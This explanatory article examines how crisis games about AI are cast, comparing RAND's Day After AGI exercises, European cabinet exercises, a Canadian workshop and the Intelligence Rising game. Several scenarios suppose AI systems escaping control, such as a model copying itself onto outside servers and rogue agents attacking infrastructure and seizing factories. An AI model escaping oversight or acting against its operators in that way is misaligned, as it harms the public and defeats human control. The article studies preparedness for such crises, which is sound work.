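# Casting players and choosing roles for simulated AI governance crises

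## What casting a crisis game involves

In a crisis game, people make decisions in an invented crisis and then face the consequences. Armies, governments, universities and companies run such games to think about events that are too rare, dangerous or new to study from past cases. Crises over artificial intelligence (AI) fit that description well. One example is a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop them. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues trace their AI game to a role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in July 2017 (*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 2024).

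The method dates back to at least the 1820s, when two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote the rules of the first modern *Kriegsspiel* (wargame). Military writers still use the word "wargame" even for games that don't involve a war. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires a wargame to have players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences the players must respond to. A panel discussion about a hypothetical crisis is not a wargame by that standard, because nothing the panellists say changes what happens next.

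The organisers of a typical game write a scenario and give each player a role brief, which sets out what the player's side wants, knows and can do. The game then runs in turns. In each turn, the players confer, bargain and choose their actions. A facilitator, who runs the game, then tells them what has happened, and the next turn begins from there. A game played by talking around a table is called a tabletop exercise. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes games of four to eight turns, each representing one or two years.

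### Roles and players

A role is an actor that the game represents, such as the US President, an AI developer (a company that trains the most capable models) or the Chinese government. A player is the person, or sometimes the language model, that makes a role's decisions. Casting a game involves choosing which actors become roles and choosing players for them.

Crisis 2030, a two-day game described in the MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games*, had four teams: the US government, European governments, the Russian government, and private companies from the United States and Europe. Thirty people from government, industry and academia played on these teams. The organisers would have made a different game by filling the same four teams with students, or by adding a Chinese team and keeping the same thirty people.

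Early crisis games showed that the choice of players matters. In the 1950s two divisions of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on nuclear strategy, ran political-military games about the Cold War. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back. The two divisions' games may also have differed in other ways, so the contrast is a warning about the player pool (the group from which an organiser recruits) but doesn't measure its effect.

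Avin and colleagues treat the choice of roles as an open research question. Over more than 30 games, they tried heads of government, militaries, health ministries, robotics and weapons companies, think tanks, the EU and the UN, varying the list to see which stories emerged when different kinds of power were represented. A designer may also have good reason to leave an important actor unplayed. In *International Crisis Stability War Game*, Schneider tested how cyber weaknesses in nuclear command systems affect decisions in a crisis. Her 580 players, in 115 teams, all played the same side. The teams' choices are easier to compare without a live opponent who behaves differently from one session to the next, but nobody can learn from such a game how the opponent would choose.

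The military handbooks emphasise different qualities in players. NATO Allied Command Transformation wants players who are qualified for their roles, and finds little scientific evidence that uninformed players bring fresh insight. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) warns that a game may suffer if all its players are officers with the same experiences and outlook. An organiser can follow both pieces of advice, but it is demanding to find players who know their roles and also have different backgrounds and perspectives.

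### Four purposes and the cast each one needs

Organisers run crisis games to explore a problem, train players, forecast decisions or persuade an audience. Most games combine these purposes. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, credited RAND's political games with educating players, testing strategies and identifying problems for research. In 1966, Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers to choose one main aim, either giving the players experience or giving the commander information. His advice also applies to casting, because a seat filled for one purpose is often unavailable for another.

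A game meant for exploration needs a broad cast, because the organiser does not yet know where the trouble will come from. It should have a role wherever a surprising move might start, and players who understand different parts of the problem. Experts in such a game reveal how they think those parts affect each other, and their disagreements are part of what the organiser learns. The game produces a set of plausible developments, but one run cannot show that any of them is likely.

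Training games have a narrower purpose, which is to give experience to the people who will have to handle the real crisis, so those people must be the players. If a professor plays the national security adviser, the professor may learn a great deal, but the adviser learns nothing. The other roles can be played more simply. If the aim is to give American officials practice, a staff member can deliver Beijing's messages from a script, provided that the messages pose a believable problem. NATO Allied Command Transformation accepts opposing teams that work under the game director's orders for this sort of reason.

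An organiser who wants to forecast how Beijing would respond to an escaped AI model needs a credible Chinese team. Its players need to know how Chinese leaders read events and what their institutions can do, and they need a role brief that matches this knowledge and the freedom to choose their response. Washington's players matter too, since Beijing's choice will depend on what they do, but a weak Chinese team will ruin the forecast however senior the American players are.

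Sources disagree about whether games can forecast. Both handbooks state flatly that wargames are not predictive, but the British one also mentions some evidence that role-play predicts decisions in conflicts better than a lone expert or game theory does. Avin and colleagues rest part of their case for AI games on similar research. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because predicting which of a few options one party will take is a more modest aim than predicting the course of a whole crisis from a single run.

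Persuasion depends on the audience. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France, with Britain coming to the aid of Belgium. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel with 42 vessels in seven days. In the game only 22 transports were running by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, by which time the Germans had won. One of the game's architects made sure that Parliament heard of it, and new mobilisation plans followed. (The UK Ministry of Defence, which tells the story, also lists the Entente Cordiale among the results. Britain and France had signed that in 1904, so its account of the game's influence is probably generous.)

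An audience has to believe that the players decided as the real people would, and the simplest way to achieve this is to cast people the audience already trusts, or the audience itself. The same handbook describes how the head of FMC Corporation, an American maker of armoured vehicles, wanted a merger with a division of General Dynamics. In a game about the merger, his own team could not strike the deal and found a better partner. He had them repeat the game with different assumptions, and accepted the result after they reached the same answer each time. He could have dismissed a team of outside consultants more easily. However, a sponsor can also choose players to get the answer it wants. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, the usual trick is to pick a weak adversary team so that the friendly side looks good.

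### Twelve people and an escaped model

Suppose an American AI developer finds that one of its models has copied itself onto rented servers outside the company, and nobody knows yet what the copy is doing. An organiser has twelve people and an afternoon to simulate this crisis.

The facilitator can cast all twelve players as the US government, with a president, a national security adviser, cabinet members and heads of agencies. The game opens when the developer calls the White House. The company has already chosen to report the escape promptly and truthfully, so no player makes those decisions. If the players then ask Beijing to help shut the servers down, the facilitator has to invent the reply. The players do act out the disagreements inside the government themselves, including who has the legal authority to act, whether to keep the escape secret and whether to seize the company's computers.

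Or she can form four teams of three: the US government, the developer, a rival developer and the Chinese government. The developer's players may withhold the news for a day, hoping to fix the problem quietly. The rival may offer help or leak the story. When the US team asks the Chinese team for assistance, the three Chinese players have to decide what to ask for in return. Teammates will still argue to some extent, though three people will hardly reproduce the divisions of a cabinet.

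Her last option is to give each person a different actor to play. To the four above she might add the EU, the UK, a Chinese developer, the company that owns the servers, a newspaper, a protest movement, the UN and the escaped model. Surprises can then come from many more places. But one person has to play the whole United States, and the President and the Pentagon can clash only if the organiser gives them two of her twelve seats.

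The three casts differ in how many pairs of actors can bargain. With n actors, each can bargain with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2.

| Cast | Actors played (n) | Pairs that can bargain | People per actor | What the facilitator or author still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government | 1 | 0 | 12 | Every choice by the developer, Beijing and everyone else outside the US government |
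| Four teams | 4 | 6 | 3 | Choices by allies, the press, the public, the owner of the servers and the model |
| Twelve actors | 12 | 66 | 1 | Choices by anyone not among the twelve, and any split inside an actor |

The formula counts actors, not individual people. Twelve members of one government form 66 pairs, but they count as one actor because they must settle on a single policy and none of them can leave to make a deal with someone else.

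More pairs also take more time. If every pair talks for ten minutes per turn, four teams of three can finish in ten minutes, because each team can send one member to each of the other three. Twelve separate players can hold at most six conversations at once, so their 66 conversations need eleven rounds, or 110 minutes per turn. In practice, most of those pairs would never speak. If the protest movement and the Chinese developer reach no agreement, the organiser cannot tell whether they had nothing to offer each other or ran out of time.

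The right-hand column of the table is never empty. The scenario's author decides what unplayed actors do before the game or on a fixed schedule, and the facilitator decides everything else they do. The author and facilitator also decide events that no actor controls, such as whether an attempted shutdown works. If a game's rules fix in advance which result follows from which action, whoever wrote the rules makes some of these decisions instead of the facilitator.

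One of the games that Avin and colleagues ran had just three players, the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. The facilitator determined technological progress and the effects of the players' actions. In the game's final state, set in 2035, unemployment was 17.1 per cent, and people were mostly content thanks to social services such as a universal basic income. A player may well have introduced the basic income, but nobody played the public, so the public's contentment is the facilitator's view of how people would react to mass unemployment rather than a finding of the game.

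The UK Ministry of Defence warns that those who run a game may become a "dominant player", and it considers this danger worst where the game is meant mainly to produce players' decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede this danger in their own AI game, where the scenarios that unfold depend on the facilitators' background knowledge.

### Mirror-imaging

A player cast in a role may not decide as the real actor would. The most common error is what intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a foreign decision-maker reasons and chooses as one would oneself. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles written for internal use at the CIA, describes the error in the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*. Analysts who do not know how the other side thinks assume that it will act as the United States would in its place. Heuer treats a sentence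 that starts "if I were running the Indian Government" as a sign of mirror-imaging.

His example dates from 1977, when American intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, tended to dismiss the evidence. They reasoned that South Africa had no enemy against which a nuclear weapon would be useful, so its government would not want one. But they were judging South Africa's interests from an American point of view, when the question was how the South African government saw those interests.

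In the twelve-person game, the risk is clearest for the three people who play the Chinese government, if none of them knows much about it. They may agree to help shut down the servers because that is what they would want in Beijing's place. Leaving China out of the cast does not remove the risk, since the facilitator must then answer for Beijing and can make the same mistake with nobody at the table to object. Heuer thought that acting out a role with other players could break an analyst's habits of mind in a way that imagining another country's reaction does not. He also thought an analyst could not do this alone. A facilitator who makes up Beijing's reply between other tasks is much closer to an analyst working alone than to a player acting out a role.

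## RAND's Day After AGI exercises: officials and analysts as one government

RAND usually puts all the players in its Day After AGI exercises in the same government, as in the first version of the escaped-model crisis. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is often defined as AI that could perform every intellectual task at least as well as a human, although researchers dispute the definition. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, in which cabinet members and agency heads work out what to recommend to the President. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

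Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". In *Infinite Potential*, a report on the Robot Insurgency scenario, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises and incidents, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with them all beforehand. So they use the exercises to find out what decision-makers would need to know in a crisis, which capabilities they would wish they had, and which plans (or "playbooks") someone should write in advance. A game with this aim can succeed even if its players make different decisions from the real cabinet, as long as they run into the problems it would face.

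### A committee meeting in two hours

The format goes back to the 1990s, when RAND ran exercises on information warfare. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes sessions in which senior members of the national security community worked through an invented crisis with people from telecommunications and information-systems companies.

The current version takes ten to sixteen people and lasts two hours. Players don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat the exercise often and with many kinds of people. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of their objectives, the courses of action their fictional staffs have drawn up, and the likely effects of each one. In the second turn, the expert reports new developments, usually bad ones, and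 the group repeats the discussion. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to look for ways to prevent it.

The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that politics, diplomacy and technical weaknesses are much the same as today, except where the scenario changes them.

Smith and colleagues ask for "light roleplay", in which each player represents the interests and responsibilities of a post but does not have to stick to them or imitate anyone who has held the job. If the player in the Treasury's seat recommends shutting down a large part of the internet, she may be saying what she thinks a Treasury secretary would recommend or what she herself thinks wise after the briefing. Light roleplay allows both, and a notetaker cannot tell which she is doing. RAND asks some other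 groups in the series to speak from their own experience instead of as members of the National Security Council.

RAND writes both turns of the scenario beforehand, and Smith and colleagues do not describe any step where the players' first decisions change the second briefing. A group that recommends preparing for war gets the same news a week later as a group that recommends patience. By NATO Allied Command Transformation's standard, a Day After exercise is therefore closer to a structured discussion than to a wargame.

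### The fifty players of Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

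The RAND team began its search for officials with people whose current or last office dealt substantially with AI policy. It then added officials from agencies with national security duties that AGI might affect, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by other invitees or RAND's own AI experts. The team sent invitations to the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and to the intelligence agencies. Most of the serving officials who came were civil servants, with some political appointees and several military officials. The former officials included deputy secretaries from more than one administration. RAND chose analysts from its own staff, universities and other think tanks for their knowledge of AI and its implications for national security.

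The table shows Smith and colleagues' counts of participants in each run. The totals and the last row are sums of those counts. "Principals" are senior decision-makers, as opposed to staff.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
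| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |
| Officials among them | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 17 |

Only 17 of the players, about a third, had worked in government at these levels, and 11 of them sat in the same room. In the third run, junior analysts made up three quarters of those playing the President's most senior advisers.

The table differs slightly from the surrounding text. Smith and colleagues write that two groups included principals playing posts they knew directly, and that the other two mixed former principals with analysts. Every run would then have had at least one principal, but the table lists none in run 3. The discrepancy doesn't affect the overall picture, because the table clearly shows that one run was all officials and the others were mostly analysts.

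Smith and colleagues do not separate their findings by group, so their report does not show whether officials and analysts saw the crisis differently in these four runs. They report that players raised a point "in all exercises", "in two exercises" or "in one exercise", but never identify the runs or what kind of player spoke. In one run, for instance, players pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need another way to talk to its partners. If the eleven officials raised this, it may reflect experience of how the government communicates in an emergency, but if it came from the third run, nine junior analysts and three colleagues thought of something that the officials missed. Knowing which group raised it would help an organiser decide whom to invite.

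Points that came up in two runs are no easier to attribute. Players in two runs discussed how the public would react, and disagreed about whether civilians should be encouraged to destroy dangerous machines themselves. The all-official run is in three of the six possible pairs among the four runs, so a reader can only guess whether the officials took part in this argument.

Even a full breakdown would support only modest conclusions. Only one run consisted entirely of officials, and a single group can differ from the others for many reasons. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action over the series, so the runs differed in more than their players.

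The findings common to all four runs are better supported. Every group wanted to know who was behind the attack, feared further attacks, looked for ways to shut down infected machines and wanted to strike back at the rogue agents. These concerns arose among eleven officials and also in a group with one official among twelve, which suggests that they do not depend much on the mix of players. They may well depend on the scenario, though, because all four groups heard much the same briefing, and almost anyone would ask who the attacker was if the briefing left it out.

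RAND's recruitment also limits the results. RAND wanted both technical experts and officials without a technical background, but the second group was still largely people who were interested in AI or whose work it might affect. A real Principals Committee will include people who have given AI little thought. They might take longer to accept that a machine is acting on its own, or refuse to believe it, and these exercises would tend to miss those reactions.

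### Beijing's part in the crisis

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the right response depended on whether China had launched the attack. The players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and that they would want a forceful response to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had escaped control, the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the government could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

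In the second turn the scenario clears China of the attack, and all four groups concluded that cooperation with Beijing would be vital. They recommended setting up a back channel in advance so that the two governments would already be familiar with the threat. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

No player could answer for the Chinese government. A Chinese team might have refused to share data about its own networks, asked for an American concession over Taiwan, or suspected that the "rogue" agents were an American weapon. It might also have agreed at once, because the agents were spreading through Chinese systems as well. Each reaction would have given the American players a different problem. They would also have learned whether their responses really were incompatible, because a Chinese team that saw American forces moving in one turn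 would have had to decide in the next whether to take a call from Washington.

Unlike the facilitator in the twelve-person example, the one in Robot Insurgency never had to invent China's replies, because the format has no point at which Beijing answers. Each player could keep their own assumptions about Chinese intentions, which makes mirror-imaging easy. The recommendation of a back channel is still useful, since having one does little harm if Beijing never answers, but the exercise cannot show that the channel would work.

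Other organisers have filled the seat. In an exercise that CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes, members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine played Beijing. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

Private companies were missing as well. The players noted that most AI talent works in the private sector, that the government would need information from the owners of affected networks, and that shutting down robots would require help from the firms that make and operate them, some of which are foreign. An AI developer might have told the committee that its model was not involved, or asked for legal immunity before sharing anything. The information-warfare exercises of the 1990s did include people from the industries concerned.

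### Moonshots, viruses and business leaders

RAND's reports on the different scenarios share a main title. The *Infinite Potential* report by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) covers six runs of Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have already passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. The players again advised the President in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor.

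Their advice depended largely on whether they believed the technical claims and whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who worried more about the dangers of the technology were willing to give up some of the lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. In the committee format, players could not find out whether China would accept such an understanding or how it would react to an American attempt to slow it down. They also could not question the company's managers about their claim.

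Predd and colleagues sort some of their findings by what the players believed, not by where they worked. An organiser who fills a committee with people who fear China's lead will probably get a recommendation to race, whatever the members' job titles. It would help to know whether officials and analysts differed in their beliefs, because an organiser can see a person's employer on an invitation list but has to ask what they believe.

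Viral Uplift is the largest set of runs with a published count of players. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants, about twelve in each. The players were senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of *Infinite Potential* (2026), they simulated a National Security Council response. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players debated whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats or only makes existing ones worse, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning.

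Biologists can say much about that last point without anyone playing a foreign power. The players also discussed thresholds for deterrence and escalation, where the lack of foreign players matters more, because a threat deters only if the other side believes it. Ten groups of Americans can agree on a threshold without learning how the government being warned would interpret it.

RAND has also cast players as business and civil society leaders, in a separate scenario described on Society Speaks' page on *Infinite Potential* (2026). *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on observations from five tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research to study how such leaders could reduce the risks of AI where governments fall short. Separate exercises for company leaders and the Principals Committee show what each group thinks it needs, but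 an organiser who wants to see them bargain with each other would have to put them in the same game.

### European cabinets and a national champion

RAND Europe ran three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. All the players were senior government officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that fifteen to twenty officials in each country played members of a Cabinet. Senior officials more often advise ministers than serve as ministers, so many of the players probably played the ministers they work for.

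Their crisis involves FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government has publicly supported and funded. Criminals use FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use, because people can switch to a model the government does not control.

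This scenario gives the government a conflict of interest. If the ministers act against the developer, they admit that their own policy failed and damage a company they had treated as a strategic asset, but if they protect it, the attacks continue. A cast of ministers can play out this dilemma well without anyone playing the developer, because the state's own money and reputation are at stake. The American players in Robot Insurgency never faced this choice because the developer, if there was one, was unknown.

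The European officials could not assess the model's risks themselves. They depended on what the developer chose to disclose, and its assessments might be biased in its own favour. One proposed remedy was to use public funding and government contracts as leverage to obtain more information. This was a reasonable suggestion, but it went untested because nobody played the developer. Such a player could have withheld a damaging result to see whether the ministers would really cut off a company they had praised in public.

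The players also spent time arguing over what they were facing instead of dealing with it, because nobody had agreed beforehand when a run of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. Officials are well placed to recognise this problem, and Shamir and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds in advance. They also found that national agencies had no basic assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so the players could not decide what to protect first.

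### The Canadian workshop

About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 for a day of discussion. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's Prime Minister and Cabinet. Participants read a background paper in advance and worked in breakout groups, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*. They appear to have spoken as themselves, without representing assigned posts or facing the consequences of decisions.

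The workshop covered five possible states of the world in 2030. In the mildest, AI has hardly improved, and in the most dangerous, humans have lost control of a system far more capable than they are. The other three are a world of widely used but fragile AI, a rivalry between two or more controllable superintelligences, and a world in which a single actor controls the only superintelligence. A Day After exercise spends two hours on one crisis and one government's response to it, whereas the workshop's Canadian participants could compare very different futures and ask which policies would help in most of them.

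They could also propose measures that no current government would accept. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose not to limit the policy options to those that are politically feasible today, reasoning that a crisis can quickly change what is feasible. Their recommendations include preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. A player acting as an American cabinet member would find it hard to recommend this during an emergency, and an observer could learn something from that reluctance about how a government might behave. The workshop instead provides evidence of what informed people, after consideration, think governments should do.

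Industry representatives gave the Canadians knowledge that the Robot Insurgency groups lacked. But the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This helps intelligence officials speak freely. It also tends to leave readers with the same difficulty as the RAND exercise, because they cannot easily tell which proposals came from officials and which from the companies the proposals would affect.

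### The case for officials

Officials know what the government can do, who has to approve it and how long that takes. In Robot Insurgency, players concluded that the US government would be poor at shutting down internet-connected machines and had no good list of the infrastructure most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. A claim that the government lacks a capability is stronger evidence from a former deputy secretary than from a junior analyst, who may be making a sensible guess. Smith and colleagues attribute such claims to "participants", so readers cannot weigh them by who made them.

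This knowledge also makes the internal argument more realistic. Someone who has worked at the Treasury is more likely to ask what a shutdown would do to payments, and to know which other departments would object. The RAND team looked for officials from many agencies because the scenario affected so many of them. To test whether officials also choose differently from students or other experts, researchers have given the same decisions to several kinds of people.

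The other argument for casting officials is that they can use what they learn. A serving official who discovers in an exercise that nobody has a plan for cutting off a data centre can go back to the office and ask for one. The Robot Insurgency table counts current and former officials together, so it does not show how many of the 17 could do that. Smith and colleagues also do not follow up with the players to see whether anyone wrote a plan. Former officials may return to government or advise people in it, but training them is weaker preparation than training the person who will be on duty.

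Senior people are also hard to get for more than an afternoon. RAND's two-hour format partly addresses this, though Smith and colleagues say they chose it so that they could repeat the exercise with different audiences. The short format leaves out things that would make the game more demanding, such as advance reading, further turns and negotiations with other teams. An organiser who insists on officials will often have to leave these out too.

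### Downes-Martin's objections

Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, doubted that experienced players solve the problems of a game about the future. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (Downes-Martin, 2009), his speaker's notes for a roundtable at the National Defense University, argues that people are bad at predicting their own decisions. It relies on research by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that even a thoughtful person trying to get it right cannot estimate how he would have acted with different information. Players in a game must imagine a different situation and decide as they would in it. Downes-Martin thought that organisers could not dismiss this problem for situations that nobody has experienced, such as nuclear war or a large war with China. A worldwide outbreak of AI agents is surely another such situation.

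If he is right, seniority does little to help players predict what they would do in a crisis. A former cabinet member may know exactly how the Principals Committee works and still be wrong about what she would recommend with 26 people dead and the power failing.

One reply is that a player makes an actual decision, rather than predicting one, if the game puts her under pressure and makes her face the consequences. The stakes are lower, but she may still surprise herself. This reply is weaker for a two-hour discussion with light roleplay and a second turn that comes whatever the players decide. A player there who says "I would shut down the network" is doing something close to the predicting that Downes-Martin had in mind.

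Downes-Martin's own advice is a better defence of RAND's approach. He told organisers to study how players interpret the information they receive and why they reject other options, instead of relying on the decisions themselves. Smith and colleagues follow part of this advice. They mainly report the judgments that the players' recommendations depended on, such as whether China was involved, and say much less about the options players rejected. They also plan future runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four would show how better information changes the recommendations, which is the comparison Downes-Martin asked for. It would be most convincing if the groups were otherwise alike.

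Downes-Martin also worried about players who overrate their own expertise. He cited the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who found that people in the lowest quarter by ability tend to place themselves in the second-highest quarter. New subjects make this worse, since hardly anyone is an expert yet. In one game he discussed, several players claimed world-class expertise in twenty or more new concepts. An organiser who fills such a game with confident beginners will learn how beginners struggle with the concepts, but little about how experts would use them.

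For a game about an AI crisis, this may be acceptable. Whoever holds office during a real crisis will have to handle it, and few of these officials will be experts in AI. Downes-Martin accepted that a game with beginners can show what training they need, and RAND's lists of missing capabilities and plans are similarly useful. He also recommended testing players' knowledge and bringing the same people back repeatedly, which conflicts with RAND's aim of reaching many different audiences. RAND's expert briefing helps, but two hours is too short for players to become experts on rogue AI agents.

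Downes-Martin argued that people who cannot predict their own decisions will do no better at predicting other people's, and that few players can truly think like decision-makers from another culture. His argument partly supports an all-American cast. He considered American players' interpretations of an adversary valid evidence, even when mistaken, because real American officials would probably interpret it in a similar way. Robot Insurgency can therefore show what Americans fear or hope about Beijing. But he also wanted to compare players' interpretations with the opposing team's actual intentions, which is impossible without a Chinese team.

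Players may also have their own aims. According to Downes-Martin, many want to please their boss or their service and will defend its favourite weapon or procedure. Serving officials are more tempted to do this than people who have left government, because they still answer to that boss after the game. RAND's format may encourage a milder version of this behaviour, since players can ask for any number of new capabilities without paying for them or giving up something else. Downes-Martin's remedy was to make players explain the risks and disadvantages of their choices. A Day After facilitator could do this by giving the committee a fixed budget and asking what it would leave out.

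Downes-Martin's (2012) final complaint in *Your boss, players and sponsor* concerned rank. He recalled a retired three-star officer who led a team in a game sponsored by a serving four-star officer. The retired officer redesigned the game during play, and the results suffered badly. Downes-Martin blamed the game's director for lacking the skill and courage to stop him. He wrote that senior people tend to overestimate their control over events and lose their specialist skills after years of managing others. These are a practitioner's conference notes, supported by one story and some general writing on leadership, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

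He advised organisers to "recruit, not invite" the people who will lead teams, rather than to avoid senior players. The director should meet each candidate early, explain the game's purpose and design, adopt any good suggestions then, and choose someone else if the candidate won't agree to play the game as designed. If a player still tries to change it on the day, the director should first ask him to return to the design, and then stop the game and call in the sponsor. Players have less opportunity to change RAND's game because the facilitator chairs the meeting and the whole scenario is written before anyone arrives.

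A senior player can still dominate the conversation even if the rules stay the same. In the second run of Robot Insurgency, three current or former principals played with six senior and four junior analysts. If the analysts deferred to the principals, the views recorded for the group may mostly be the principals' own. An organiser can guard against this by having every player write down a recommendation before the discussion starts and keeping those notes with the group's final advice.

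## Intelligence Rising: two governments and two technology companies

In Intelligence Rising, a game by academics at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University, one team plays the US government, one plays the Chinese government, and two play technology companies. Robot Insurgency had no Chinese team and nobody playing an AI developer. In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for Intelligence Rising players, the companies are Alphabet, which owns Google, and Tencent, a Chinese internet company. Microsoft and Baidu replaced them in some games.

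The teams compete over radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A session takes about four hours, and each turn covers two years. The teams first negotiate, then each commits to two policy actions, such as a treaty, a new regulation or the theft of a rival's research, without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team also divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances must come before others. Teams can keep any of this secret. The facilitator works out all the results together, using dice and each team's scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and money. The next turn starts from those results, so players, unlike RAND's, have to live with their decisions.

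Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as mainly a teaching tool that also helps people explore possible futures. The first aim listed in *Intelligence Rising*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, is to make such AI, and its risks, feel more plausible to policy teams and students. A teaching game doesn't need the accurate Chinese team that a forecast would.

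### From free choice to a fixed cast

The role-play of July 2017 had three players and, according to CSER, "did not end well". For the next two years players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they liked. Depending on the session, players either spent 15 to 30 minutes each with the facilitator working out their roles or read up on them on their own. To keep play realistic but not too cautious, Avin and colleagues suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening.

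This freedom produced many different stories, but Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns in them. If one game has a health ministry and a robotics company, and the next has the UN and an arms manufacturer, a difference in outcome could have many causes.

In late summer 2019 the designers met in Oxford for a five-day workshop and decided on the cast. The version Avin and colleagues describe had eight players, two per team. Each government had a president and a defence minister, and each company had a chief executive and a head of the AI lab. Players on the same team could therefore disagree, for example if a president wanted a treaty and the defence minister did not.

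The cast follows from the designers' questions. They wanted to know how relations between the United States and China affect which technologies get built, how states deal with companies that grow rich from AI, and how companies weigh risky research against products that make money now. They also asked how far a state would pay for the damage its own corporate champions cause. Studying those relationships requires at least one government and one company, and comparing the two countries requires a pair for each, which makes four teams. None of the questions requires a European government or a protest movement.

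Gruetzemacher and colleagues give a further reason from the free-form games. Players whose actors neither conducted advanced AI research nor had authority to govern it had few actions available and seldom changed the outcome. An organiser with few seats can use this finding to choose roles, since a player with nothing to do will learn little. But it is weak evidence that such actors would not matter in reality. The facilitator decided what a campaign group or a small country could achieve, so one who believed that large companies held the power would tend to produce games in which they did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a full-scale wargame with many more actors would be worth running, although they suspect the extra actors would make little difference. Avin and colleagues list the focus on powerful actors among the game's limitations.

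### The missing start-ups

The designers chose very large firms for the company roles because they expected AI research to concentrate in a few places. In 2019 many of the best researchers worked at Alphabet's DeepMind, and their successes attracted others. Since then the cost of computing power has favoured rich companies even more. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that start-ups could keep competing unless they found larger partners, as OpenAI had in Microsoft and Anthropic in Alphabet and Amazon.

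The designers were right about the cost but didn't foresee which companies would lead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that the game had no team for start-ups, which came to lead the field. A Microsoft team can stand in for OpenAI as long as the two companies want the same thing. But players can't act out a dispute between them, such as Microsoft threatening to withhold computing power unless OpenAI releases its model sooner, or OpenAI looking for another investor. A government team also has only one company to talk to, when in a real emergency it might hear different accounts from the developer and the owner of the data centres.

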